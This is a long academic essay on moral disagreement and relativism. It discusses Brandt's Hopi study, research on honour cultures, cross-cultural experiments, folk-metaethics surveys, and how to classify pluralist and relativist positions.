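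Defenders of Brandt's test might say that Caligula is not impartial. If impartiality means applying one's principles to everyone alike, he could pass by accepting that others may torture him, as Hare's fanatic accepts his own death. He fails if it means giving everyone's suffering equal weight, but then the test includes a moral standard and no longer removes only non-moral mistakes.

### Brandt and the Hopi

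The Caligula example shows at most that a moral disagreement could survive correction. How much actual disagreement would survive is partly an empirical question. Anthropologists have described very different moral codes since the early twentieth century, but Brandt found that their reports seldom showed whether two groups differed in their values or only in their beliefs about the world. So he studied the Hopi of the American Southwest himself and published the results in 1954.

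Brandt's best-known example concerns Hopi children, who sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets, playing with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why the Hopi minded this less than he expected white Americans to. His informants did not think that animals lack feeling or that they are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. If anything, he thought, they saw animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that such fieldwork makes confident conclusions difficult.

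Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that such studies can establish very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, she appealed to the idea of situational meaning, which comes from Gestalt psychology. What people say and do has a meaning specific to their culture, so an outsider cannot be sure that two cultures are judging the same thing. For example, burning a father's body meant honouring him among the Greeks but would have meant desecration among the Callatiae. She thought that no one who claims to have found an unresolvable disagreement between cultures could overcome this problem.

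One answer is that careful observation and interviews can often reveal what a practice means to people, as Brandt tried to do. Another is that if outsiders could never learn this, nobody could use anthropology to show that societies agree either. The second answers a universalist who relies on evidence of agreement, but not one who says only that Brandt has not proved his case. To explain the Hopi example, though, a critic should be able to suggest what the children's play might have meant that would make it acceptable to an outsider with the same values. Without such a suggestion, Brandt's conclusion is more plausible, even if a single set of interviews is weak evidence for it.

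### Cultures of honour

John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias have tried to strengthen Brandt's case with later work in psychology. Their main example is research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) on violence among white Americans. In a culture of honour, an insult suggests that a man is weak enough to bully, so he has to either make the other person take it back or punish him. Nisbett and Cohen traced this code in the American South to settlers from remote parts of Britain who lived by herding. Herds are easy to steal, and where the law offers little protection, a reputation for violence deters thieves. Nisbett and Cohen argued that the code has outlasted the conditions that produced it.

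White men in the South were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that arose from arguments, but not in killings during robberies and other serious crimes. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts.

Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of US employers from an invented job applicant, a hard-working 27-year-old man from Michigan with one conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him, and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic than northern ones towards the killer, but the two groups did not differ towards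 the thief. One southern employer told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation, and invited him to visit.

In a laboratory study, white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples and then walked down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the experimenters bumped into some of them and insulted them. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85 per cent in insulted southerners and about 40 per cent in southerners who were not insulted. Testosterone, which is associated with aggression, rose by about 14 per cent in insulted southerners and 4 per cent in the others. The insult made little difference to either hormone in northerners.

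Doris and Stich argue that this difference would probably survive Brandt's corrections. Southerners do not seem to be making an exception for themselves, since the employers were sympathetic to a stranger from Michigan. The two groups agree about what happened and that it was an insult. There is no sign that a cognitive impairment explains southerners' values. Southerners might change their minds if they vividly grasped how much violence their code causes, but they might also decide that honour is worth the violence.

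Several critics doubt that these studies reveal a disagreement about what is permissible. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think that northerners and southerners both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. Brian Leiter suggests that southerners may just be more willing to forgive it. Leiter's suggestion seems right about the letters, because an employer can forgive a man without thinking that he did nothing wrong, and the southern employer who replied warmly called the killing "an unfortunate incident". The hormone results are weaker evidence still, because a man can be furious at an insult and believe that he ought to walk away. The survey answers are the best evidence, because they concern whether violence is justified.

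Demetriou's *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes the claim that herding explains honour cultures, and treats honour as a set of norms for competitions over prestige. On this account, honour differs from liberal morality even more deeply than Doris and Plakias thought. But honour's principles have a lasting appeal and seem plausible in some settings, which Demetriou takes to support a pluralism that realists can accept. A universalist could accept much of this pluralism too, if differences between the settings explain why different conduct is right in each.

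A universalist can also follow David Hume, who traced moral differences to shared principles of human nature. According to *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity*, sceptics have not found a single case that cannot be explained this way. The strength of this approach depends on how general the shared principles are. Northerners and southerners may both value self-respect and peace, but those shared values do not settle whether a man may hit someone who has insulted him.

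### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias also used a study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, in which Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities do not punish somebody immediately, the townspeople will riot and kill many people. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they decide to frame an innocent man.

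The American students tended to say that the authorities had not done the right thing, while the Chinese students tended to say that they had, and that the townspeople were responsible for the innocent man's punishment. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering. Neither group had a stake in an imaginary town, so Doris and Plakias concluded that bias was not a plausible explanation and that the disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions.

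The factual questions make this study more useful than most for the correction test, but they did not cover every relevant belief. Students might also have disagreed about how likely the fraud was to come to light, or whether officials with this power would use it again. Fitzpatrick, who lists the data as unpublished, adds that the answers show a good deal of agreement. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man, which suggests that they also cared about his liberty. Both groups seem to value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. Fitzpatrick thinks this is arguably less of a problem for realists than disagreement about basic values. But the two families also disagree about weight, and a universalist who thinks only one ranking is correct still has to explain how one of them has gone wrong.

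Other studies have tested the principles behind verdicts. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge causing harm by acting to be worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Mayan people in a nearby town and Western internet users judged the action substantially worse. Fraser and Hauser find this study more persuasive than the honour studies. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones, and found that an agent's intentions had a major effect on moral judgement in some societies and little or none in others. Both studies give good evidence that people differ in the standards they apply, but neither tested whether people would keep those standards after thinking about them carefully.

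### Norms that societies share

Doris and Plakias looked for disagreement, but a fair estimate must also include evidence of agreement. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and some traditional Buddhist texts as well as in the West. Many otherwise different societies prohibit killing, lying, stealing and adultery. John Mikhail (2011) has documented striking similarities across cultures in judgements and norms about battery (unlawful physical contact). Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have argued from this kind of evidence that all societies share a minimal morality. Hans Küng argued that the major religions share an ethic of respect for life, fair distribution, truthfulness and the moral equality of men and women.

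General prohibitions can conceal a lot of disagreement. The community that executes suspected witches also prohibits murder, and societies that forbid killing have disagreed about war, infanticide and who counts as a full member of the community. Küng's claim about the equality of men and women is the hardest to reconcile with how religious communities have lived. Still, the agreement has some content, since hardly any society permits people to kill their neighbours whenever they like. Extreme relativists think a morality that did permit this would be as correct as any other, but they cannot use the actual diversity of moralities to support that claim.

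Donald Davidson thought we could know without fieldwork that moral disagreement is limited, because we can translate what people say only if we assume that they agree with us about most things. If a community seemed to have mostly false beliefs about trees, we should suspect that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". He held that the same is true of moral words. Critics answer that some words work differently. We can recognise that people in another society find different things funny without concluding that we have mistranslated their word for "amusing". Even if Davidson is right, the agreement we have to assume might be so basic that two groups could still disagree about honour or the treatment of animals.

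Agreement between societies is also weaker evidence for universalism than it seems. Societies might share a rule against casual killing because no society could last without one. The spread of human rights might partly reflect the influence of powerful countries, and Fitzpatrick points out that one culture's dominance would not show that people are converging on the truth. Shared norms are also compatible with a pluralism that has common limits, such as Wong's or Foot's.

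### Whether error explains the rest

Realists have several ways to explain disagreements that look fundamental. Boyd predicted that agreement about non-moral facts would remove almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues. Thomas Nagel and Shafer-Landau pointed to self-interest, which leads people to resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. Self-interest may explain why people disagree more about ethics than about chemistry, but it explains little about the students judging an imaginary town. It is also often hard to show that self-interest causes an actual dispute.

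David Brink offered a more general explanation, that people have not reflected enough. Many philosophers think moral inquiry requires reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit. Participants in surveys and experiments have rarely done this. A southerner who thinks an insult justifies violence may also hold principles about proportionate punishment that conflict with that view, and he might give it up once he noticed the conflict.

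Fitzpatrick supports this reply with psychological research, including a model of moral thinking that Stich helped to develop. The research suggests that most everyday moral judgements are fast, automatic reactions. Some people, for example, immediately condemn consensual incest between siblings but cannot state a principle that explains why. If the people in the honour and magistrate studies were reporting such reactions, we can infer little from their disagreement about what they would think after careful inquiry. Fitzpatrick concludes only that Doris and his colleagues have more work to do, not that the studies pose no challenge to realism.

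This is a good objection to treating the studies as evidence of fundamental disagreement, but it does not show that reflection would lead to agreement. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's views fit together, and people who start from different values may end up with different coherent views, as in the case of Caligula. Leiter thinks philosophers are the best test because they have spent the most time reflecting and know one another's arguments. Among them, utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes acts right. Parfit argued in 1984 that secular moral reasoning has a short history and it is too early to give up hope of agreement. That was reasonable then, but it becomes less convincing the longer the disagreement lasts.

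Brink's explanation also risks circularity. Nobody has stated precisely how much reflection is enough, so a universalist could always say that people who still disagree have not reflected enough. Doris and Stich raise a similar problem about charges of irrationality. To show that southerners are irrational, a critic would need evidence of some defect other than their view about insults, and evidence that the defect causes the view. The witch case meets this standard because we can establish that curses do not kill without first deciding whether the executions are wrong.

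### Who has to prove what

Doris and Stich think the burden of argument lies with realists who claim that southerners would change their minds if they were vividly aware of the facts. Universalists can answer that people have given up many firmly held moral views after learning more, so nobody should assume that the southerners' view would survive. The encyclopedia entry on moral disagreement gives both sides a reason for caution. Philosophers don't yet agree on which influences count as shortcomings, so any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive without them is premature.

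An anti-realist who argues that there are no objective moral facts because ideal judges would still disagree has to support the claim that they would. Smith has to support the opposite claim, because agreement among fully rational people is part of what he means by moral objectivity. Whether Brandt's theory leads to relativism depends on whether such disagreement would persist, so he needed evidence before he could say whether it did. Realists such as Shafer-Landau do not have to predict agreement, but if two well-informed, impartial and consistent families could still disagree, realists have to explain how either family could find out that it was wrong.

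## What people say when asked whether one side must be mistaken

When two people disagree about honour or duty to parents, philosophers ask whether one of them must be mistaken. Psychologists have put that question to students, children and online volunteers. They want to know what people think they are claiming when they call an act wrong, because several arguments in metaethics rely on an answer.

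Cognitivists argue from how people talk. Mackie's error theory depends on a stronger premise, that people who call slavery wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they mean only that slavery violates their own community's standards, many of their claims are true and they are not making the general error Mackie alleges. Realists such as David Brink and David McNaughton use the same premise to defend objective moral truth. They argue that morality seems to ordinary people to be a matter of truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks, and that we should accept how it seems unless there are strong objections. Researchers call people who see morality this way objectivists.

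### Bank robbery and Frank Sinatra

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), conventions (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) and tastes (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view, two of them ethical, and said that someone else had disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that the student might be mistaken, or something else.

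An answer scored 3 if the student called the statement true or false and thought that somebody was mistaken. It scored 1 if the student called the statement an opinion and thought that nobody had to be mistaken, and 2 if the student gave one answer of each kind. A second experiment, with 76 participants, replaced the first question with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?"

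| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Conventions | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Tastes | 1.34 | 1.43 |

These averages, which make people look almost as objectivist about ethics as about facts, cover only views that students held firmly, and students who agreed more strongly with an ethical statement also tended to treat it as more objective. Responses across all the ethical statements were much more mixed. In the first experiment, 68 per cent of students marked the statement that opening fire on a crowd is wrong as true, but only 8 per cent did so for the statement about assisted death and 2 per cent for the one about abortion, although on average students agreed with both. Only 13 of the 50 students put all the ethical statements in the same category.

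No cognitivist or non-cognitivist theory divides moral sentences in this way. Perhaps students called controversial claims "opinion" regardless of their views on moral truth. They also marked conventional statements as true more often than ethical ones (55 per cent against 37), so students who called a statement true did not necessarily think it would be true whatever people believed.

Almost nobody chose the answer "you are mistaken, and the other person is correct". It was one of the 50 most objectivist answers about ethics in the first experiment and none of the 107 in the second. The self-doubt that expressivists struggle to explain may therefore be rare when people consider bank robbery, though it might be more common when they consider eating meat.

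To check whether the mixture arose because researchers had chosen which statements counted as moral, Wright, Grandjean and McWhite (2013) let participants decide. Most still treated some moral issues as objective and others as not. Psychologists call this mixture "metaethical pluralism", which is unrelated to the claim that several moralities are correct. People also differ from one another. Goodwin and Darley found more objectivism among those who based their ethics on a divine being, and *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reported that younger participants attributed less objectivity to ethical statements.

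### Classmates, warriors and Pentars

Children seem to be firm objectivists. Wainryb and colleagues (2004) asked them about two girls who disagreed over whether it was okay to hit and kick other children. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds, thought that only one girl could be right.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* that such results depend on who is disagreeing. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, most people will think one of them is wrong. But if an American and an Australian disagree, both may be right about their own hemispheres.

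Sarkissian and colleagues told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students, the person who thinks it permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

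The same order appeared when 61 students at another college considered all three judges side by side, so they apparently did not see the difference as an inconsistency to correct. It also appeared among 151 students in Singapore, with a smaller effect. Changing the nationality of Horace and Dylan from American to Algerian made little overall difference, but the judge's background still mattered. So participants answered more like appraiser relativists, who look to the standards of the person judging, than like agent relativists, who look to the standards of the person acting. They were less relativist about factual questions, such as whether pasta grows on trees. Among 88 students at Duke University, the average for disagreements with a Mamilon was 3.3 on moral questions and 5.5 on factual ones.

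These averages are compatible with many students being objectivists, because the answers about the Pentar varied too widely to have clustered near the average. It is also unclear whether students thought the Pentar was making a moral judgement, since Pentars have no interest in friendship or love and might not grasp what killing a child involves. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, varied the alien's capacity to understand the harmful act, made other changes to the design, and found high rates of objectivism. This is a serious problem for the conclusion that people become relativists when they think about distant ways of life, because the students may only have doubted that the distant judge understood the question.

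### Offering more than two answers

The answers to the usual question also don't capture several metaethical positions. An emotivist thinks neither party is right or wrong. An error theorist thinks both are mistaken when one calls an act wrong and the other calls it permissible, so she would agree that at least one is mistaken, and researchers would count her as an objectivist.

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) gave participants separate answer options for realism, cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism. They first explained the difference between moral and metaethical claims and tested whether participants had understood it. They recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and excluded 55 for reasons such as careless or very fast answers. Participants considered morality in general and then particular statements, such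 as that Martin Luther King was a righteous man.

About 77 per cent of answers about morality in general were anti-realist, as were nearly 90 per cent of answers about particular statements. Participants most often took moral truth to depend on an individual's own beliefs or on the dominant beliefs of a culture. Half the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and none gave consistently realist ones.

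Pölzler and Wright's results differ from Goodwin and Darley's partly because of the scoring. Someone who thinks that the majority in each culture determines what is right there will say that one of two Americans who disagree must be mistaken. Earlier researchers counted that as an objectivist answer. Pölzler and Wright also asked about two people from different cultures, each agreeing with the majority at home, and if she said that both were right, they counted her as a cultural relativist. When they rescored their data in the older way, the realist share of answers about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

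Their own design may favour anti-realism instead, since most of their questions offered two realist answers and four anti-realist ones, and none of the statements concerned murder or rape. The wording also affected the results greatly. When one question described non-cognitivism as the view that people who call something wrong are expressing feelings and not stating a fact, 30 per cent chose it. When another compared morality to exclamations such as "Yeah!", only 3 per cent did. Both answers describe the same theory, so neither figure reliably measures its popularity.

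### Evidence against non-cognitivism

About three quarters of the answers in that study treated moral sentences as capable of being true or false. In *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) use a similar finding to argue against non-cognitivism. They assume that ordinary speakers' dispositions to apply words determine what moral sentences mean. On that assumption, if non-cognitivism is correct, competent speakers who have reflected should have the intuition that moral sentences do not aim to represent moral facts. Most of their participants did not have this intuition.

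A non-cognitivist can reject the prediction. People can use a word correctly and still misdescribe what they are doing with it, just as most English speakers use "the" correctly but could not explain its meaning. A quasi-realist would also expect people to call moral views true in the minimal sense. Pölzler and Wright tried to exclude this reading by explaining that truth-apt sentences express how things are. But in a pilot study for the 2019 paper, they asked people what they meant by moral truth, and the replies showed serious misunderstandings. If people cannot say which sense of truth they have in mind, their answers are weak evidence against non-cognitivists who accept the minimal sense.

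### Asking about mistakes directly

Someone might say that both sides of a disagreement can be right and still believe that people make moral mistakes. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) therefore asked 409 online participants, nearly all American, about mistakes directly. Participants could answer that a person can be wrong about a question by failing to grasp the objective truth, that a person can be wrong only by failing to grasp their own or their culture's beliefs, or that no error is possible. The researchers asked similar questions about moral knowledge and moral progress. One group answered about morality in general, and the other about nine statements, such as "selling children on the internet is morally wrong".

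| Subject | Objective error is possible | Objective knowledge is possible | Objective progress is possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality in general | 45% | 48% | 47% |
| Science in general | 78% | 83% | 84% |
| Particular moral statements | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| Particular scientific statements | 46% | 68% | 54% |

Participants treated morality in general much like social conventions, where 51 per cent accepted the possibility of objective error. Many seem to think that a moral mistake is a misreading of one's own moral code, or that there are no moral mistakes.

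However, the answers in the last row of the table suggest that some participants may have misread the question. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami and that the chemical formula for water is H2O. Fewer than half the answers accepted that a person could be wrong about these by missing the objective truth. Participants can hardly have thought that the shape of the earth depends on their culture. Perhaps some chose "it is not possible to make an error" because the answer seemed too obvious to get wrong. People who misread the question about the earth may also have misread it about selling children.

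Pölzler and colleagues put similar questions to 99 philosophers and philosophy students, asking them to set aside their theories and report the commitments that guide them in ordinary life. They did not predominantly accept objective moral error, knowledge or progress either.

### What people may have had in mind

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants in such studies do not interpret the questions as researchers intend. Goodwin and Darley had asked students why they thought the other person disagreed, and excluded seven of 102 responses because the students had imagined a difference in circumstances or a misreading of the statement. Bush and Moss re-examined 100 of the explanations. By their count, only 41 per cent clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, 44 per cent attributed it to something else, and 15 per cent were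 unclear. One student suggested that the person who disagreed about firing on a crowd might be thinking of protecting people from a threat. Deciding what a student meant takes some judgement, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the results would be hard to interpret even if only half as many students had attributed the disagreement to something else.

The witch case shows how a factual mistake can distort the answers. Suppose a researcher says that one person thinks it is wrong to hang the accused woman and a villager thinks it is permissible, and asks whether at least one of them must be mistaken.

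| What the participant is thinking | Answer | Researcher's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The villager is wrong, because curses do not kill | One must be mistaken | Objectivist |
| The villager's view is reasonable, given what he has been taught | Neither need be mistaken | Relativist |
| The villager is imagining a woman who really has killed someone | Neither need be mistaken | Relativist |
| Each community's standards determine what is wrong there | Neither need be mistaken | Relativist |
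| The hanging would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it | One must be mistaken | Objectivist |

Only the last two participants are answering the researcher's question. The first could be a relativist, since relativists also think the villager is wrong about curses. The second could be a realist who is being fair to the villager. A better question would describe two people who agree that the woman tried to curse her neighbours and that curses do nothing, but who disagree about whether to hang her for trying. Researchers would also have to stop participants from adding facts, such as a belief among the Mamilons that Horace's child is dangerous.

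Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether people say "both can be right" only because they think both sides are reasonable. Among 90 Duke students, they asked some whether at least one judge must be incorrect, and others whether at least one must lack good reason for their belief. On the moral cases, students tended to reject the first claim (an average of 2.93 out of 7) but leaned towards the second (4.4). So their relativist answers do not seem to come only from thinking that both sides have good reasons.

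In the same experiment, average agreement that at least one person must be incorrect was only 4.67 even for factual disagreements, not far above the midpoint. These included whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in a helicopter, and whether pasta grows on trees. Some students may have misunderstood, or been reluctant to call a member of a remote tribe wrong about anything.

In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that people give relativist or objectivist answers partly to show whether they tolerate disagreement. In their first study, 210 online participants rated a man as more tolerant and empathic, and as having a better character, if he said that each side can be correct by its own standards than if he said that there is at most one correct answer. In a later study, participants saw objectivists as more serious about morality. When participants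 were asked to answer in whatever way would impress another person, their answers varied with whether that person shared their moral view. But merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. The results are good evidence that people see relativism as tolerant, but much weaker evidence that they give relativist answers in order to seem tolerant.

To address this problem, *Experimental Philosophy, Folk Metaethics and Qualitative Methods* also recommends replacing short surveys with methods that let people explain themselves. Their explanations can expose misunderstandings, but they may still have had no view about moral objectivity before the interview.

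### How professional philosophers answer

Philosophers are much less likely to misunderstand the terms. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On a separate question, about 69 per cent favoured cognitivism and about 21 per cent non-cognitivism. The others gave answers such as "agnostic" or rejected the choice. It makes sense that more philosophers favoured cognitivism than realism, because error theorists and subjectivists are cognitivists but not realists.

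These figures show that realism is not a fringe position among people who know the arguments. But they are weak evidence that it is true, because most of those philosophers do not specialise in metaethics, and people who already believe in moral truth may be more likely to study moral philosophy.

### How the answers bear on the theories

Surveys cannot establish whether moral truths exist, but they can weaken arguments that start from what people believe. If ordinary people are not objectivists, Brink and McNaughton lose their reason for presuming realism to be true. Pölzler and Wright think the presumption may even favour anti-realism. This suggestion goes too far, given how much the results change with how questions are worded and answers are scored.

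Brink had also anticipated this kind of evidence, saying that his claim was about what moral thought and practice presuppose and was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". People can deny in a survey what they take for granted in an argument, so researchers need to look for signs of an implicit commitment. *Are People Implicitly Moral Objectivists?* describes survey experiments based on three of David Enoch's thought experiments, whose results supported the idea that people are objectivists. One of Enoch's tests is to ask whether an act would still have been wrong if our beliefs and practices had been different.

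Contextualists can explain part of the pattern in Sarkissian's experiments. Two classmates probably share the standards that "wrong" refers to, so their claims conflict, whereas a classmate and a Pentar do not share them. But this does not explain why students at one American university treated robbery and abortion so differently. A contextualist would have to add that people doubt whether they share standards on controversial questions.

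Even a clear majority for objectivism would not settle the dispute between realists and quasi-realists, because both would give the objectivist answer about slavery. They disagree about what it is to hold a moral view, and participants cannot report that by choosing an answer about who is right.

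## How the classification should treat mistaken views

A pluralist thinks that several moralities are correct but not all, while an extreme relativist thinks that all are. To tell the two apart, we need to know which moralities "all" includes. If it includes moralities that rest on a false belief or a contradiction, almost nobody is an extreme relativist. If it leaves them out, some people who look like pluralists are extreme relativists.

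### Six moralities

Suppose that the world contains only six moralities.

1. One permits the execution of suspected witches, because its followers believe that curses kill.
2. One keeps women out of public life, because its followers believe that women cannot reason about politics.
3. One holds that promises bind everybody without exception, and also that the chief may break his.
4. One puts duty to parents first.
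5. One puts personal freedom first.
6. One puts the good of the village before both.

The witch-hunting morality and the one that excludes women rest on false factual beliefs, and the one about the chief contradicts itself. Followers of the other three would keep them even if they had the facts right and reasoned without error.

Nadia thinks the three survivors are equally correct and rejects the other three moralities. If we count all six, she accepts three of them, so she is a pluralist. If we count only the survivors, she accepts all three, so she is an extreme relativist, even though her views are the same in both cases.

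| Moralities the person thinks correct | Label if we count all six | Label if we count only the three survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nihilist | Nihilist |
| Duty to parents only | Universalist | Universalist |
| Duty to parents and personal freedom | Pluralist | Pluralist |
| All three survivors | Pluralist | Extreme relativist |
| All six | Extreme relativist | Extreme relativist |

The universalist's label depends on the number of moralities she accepts, not the proportion, so dropping moralities she already rejects does not change it. The only awkward case is a universalist who expects correction to eliminate every rival to her own morality. She would then accept exactly one morality and also all that remain, which would make her an extreme relativist too. Requiring an extreme relativist to accept at least two moralities removes the overlap.

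The label matters to Nadia because "extreme relativist" is usually a criticism. She condemns the execution of suspected witches, and she would reasonably object to being told that she thinks anything goes. There are at least three rules for deciding what to count. A good rule should let people with different moral views agree on how to classify someone, and it should produce positions that somebody might actually hold. It should also handle the fourth case, in which the oracle's follower has a true view and a bad reason for it.

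### Counting every morality that anyone holds

The simplest rule is to count every morality, including mistaken ones. This looks neutral, because an anthropologist could list the moralities without deciding who is mistaken. Wong's definition of pluralism seems to follow this rule, since he contrasts his view with the view that all moralities are true and does not first exclude those with factual errors.

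The label then depends, oddly, on who happens to be alive. If the witch-hunters and the other two mistaken communities died out, Nadia would become an extreme relativist. We can avoid this by counting possible moralities as well as actual ones.

Extreme relativists would then be harder to find. They would have to accept the morality on which promises bind everybody and the chief may break his. People who sound like extreme relativists usually mean something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American Anthropological Association responded to the United Nations debate about human rights in 1947 by declaring that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Someone can accept this statement and still insist that curses do not kill, because it is about values, not every belief that a culture combines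 with them.

Extreme relativism is therefore more plausible as a claim about basic standards than about whole moralities. The witch-hunters' basic standard may be that a community should execute murderers. An extreme relativist can count that standard as correct and add that it does not support hanging a harmless woman. But someone then has to work out which of the community's standards are basic, and its members may disagree.

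The oracle's follower stays on the list under this rule, but whether he counts as correct depends on how we read "true or most justified". If honesty is required, his view that it is required is true but his reason does not justify it, and a plain count cannot record both facts.

### Counting only moralities free of non-moral mistakes

The alternative is to remove mistaken moralities before counting. Extreme relativism then becomes a view that people might hold, namely that no morality is better than another if both get the facts and the logic right. Allan's test of what ideal agents would accept works in a similar way. It has no separate category for "all", because every system that ideal agents accept counts as correct.

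If the classification removes mistaken moralities, people must agree on what counts as a mistake before they can classify anyone. They can easily agree about curses. But suppose a morality forbids work on a holy day because God commanded rest. An atheist will remove it for being based on a false belief. A believer will keep it, and may remove the atheist's morality for leaving out a command that God gave. The two could then give Nadia different labels even if they agreed completely about what she thinks.

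Some people also think that all truth is relative to a culture, including truth about curses, so they would not accept that the witch-hunters made a factual mistake. The rule works only for those who treat facts and values differently. Lukes (2012), in *Relativism Cognitive and Moral*, does so with some discomfort, finding good reasons to reject relativism about knowledge but no overwhelming reasons to reject it about morality. Most moral relativists draw the same contrast, so the rule works for most of them.

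Whether a morality is consistent can be contentious. The morality about the chief contains an outright contradiction, which everyone can recognise, but the promise-breaker in the second case is inconsistent only if moral judgements must treat like cases alike, whoever is involved. LaFollette (1991), in *The Truth in Ethical Relativism*, doubts that they must. He gives the example of a depressed woman whose friends can best help her in different ways. If they all listened sympathetically, she might sink into her troubles, and if they all gave advice, she might lose her self-respect. What each friend should do depends partly on that friend's character and history with her. LaFollette does not excuse the promise-breaker, since he thinks nobody should tailor principles to suit themselves. But he treats that as a matter of fairness, which makes the promise-breaker's fault a moral one.

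Impartiality causes the same problem, as it did with Caligula. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, notes that even a modest requirement of impartiality forbids people to discount someone's interests because she is "not one of us". Treating partiality as a non-moral mistake therefore rules out every morality that favours insiders. According to Sturgeon, Brandt later gave up many of the usual conditions on ideal judges, partly because they assumed what was in dispute.

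The rule also gives some people the wrong label. Someone who thinks all six moralities are correct, including the witch-hunters', counts as an extreme relativist, but so does Nadia, who condemns the witch-hunters. A witch-hunter who thinks only his own morality is correct would count as a nihilist, because once we remove that morality from the list, he accepts none of those that remain. But he is plainly a universalist with a false belief about curses.

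The fourth case is worse. The rule removes the morality of the oracle's follower because he has a false belief. If everyone who thought honesty was required had learned it from the oracle, the list would contain no morality that required honesty. A universalist who thinks the correct morality requires honesty would then conclude that we had removed the correct one. We could amend the rule to remove a morality only if nothing besides the false belief supports what it requires. But to apply the amended rule, we would have to answer the moral question of whether the harm that lies do is a good reason for honesty.

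### Counting all of them and giving a reason for each rejection

The remaining option is to count every morality and state separately why a person rejects some of them. Nadia is then a pluralist who rejects two moralities because they rest on false beliefs and one because it contains a contradiction, but none because of its basic standards. Omar is also a pluralist, who accepts duty to parents and the good of the village but rejects the freedom-first morality because he thinks it selfish. People who want to call Nadia an extreme relativist have noticed that, unlike Omar, she rejects nothing on moral grounds. We can state that difference without giving her the same label as someone who approves of the executions.

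This rule is the most neutral of the three because it classifies people by what they think and does not require anyone else to agree. The atheist and the believer can disagree about whether God commanded rest on the holy day and still agree that Nadia rejects the commandment because she is an atheist. The rule also correctly classifies the witch-hunter as a universalist.

Universalists can also differ in why they think rival moralities are mistaken. One may think that all of them rest on factual errors, and another that some rest on false basic standards. Only the first should expect better information to bring agreement.

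The oracle's follower fits the classification easily. The description includes both his view that honesty is required and his reason for it, so a critic can accept the view and reject the reason.

The drawback is that people often have several reasons for rejecting a morality and may not know which one matters. Nadia might object to the belief in curses and also to hanging a woman on a neighbour's word. We can ask her what she would think if curses did kill. If she would still oppose the executions because she thinks no community should execute anyone, she has a moral objection and is closer to Omar than she seemed. If she is unsure, the classification should leave her position unclear. This drawback seems minor, and counting everything and giving reasons is the best of the three rules.

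### Wong's functions of morality

Pluralists who reject a morality that survives correction need a reason beyond their own moral taste. Wong bases his on morality's functions, which are to promote cooperation without relying on force and to help each person put conflicting motives in some order. In an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, he compares moralities to bridges. People can build good bridges to many designs, but the design has to suit the job and the materials.

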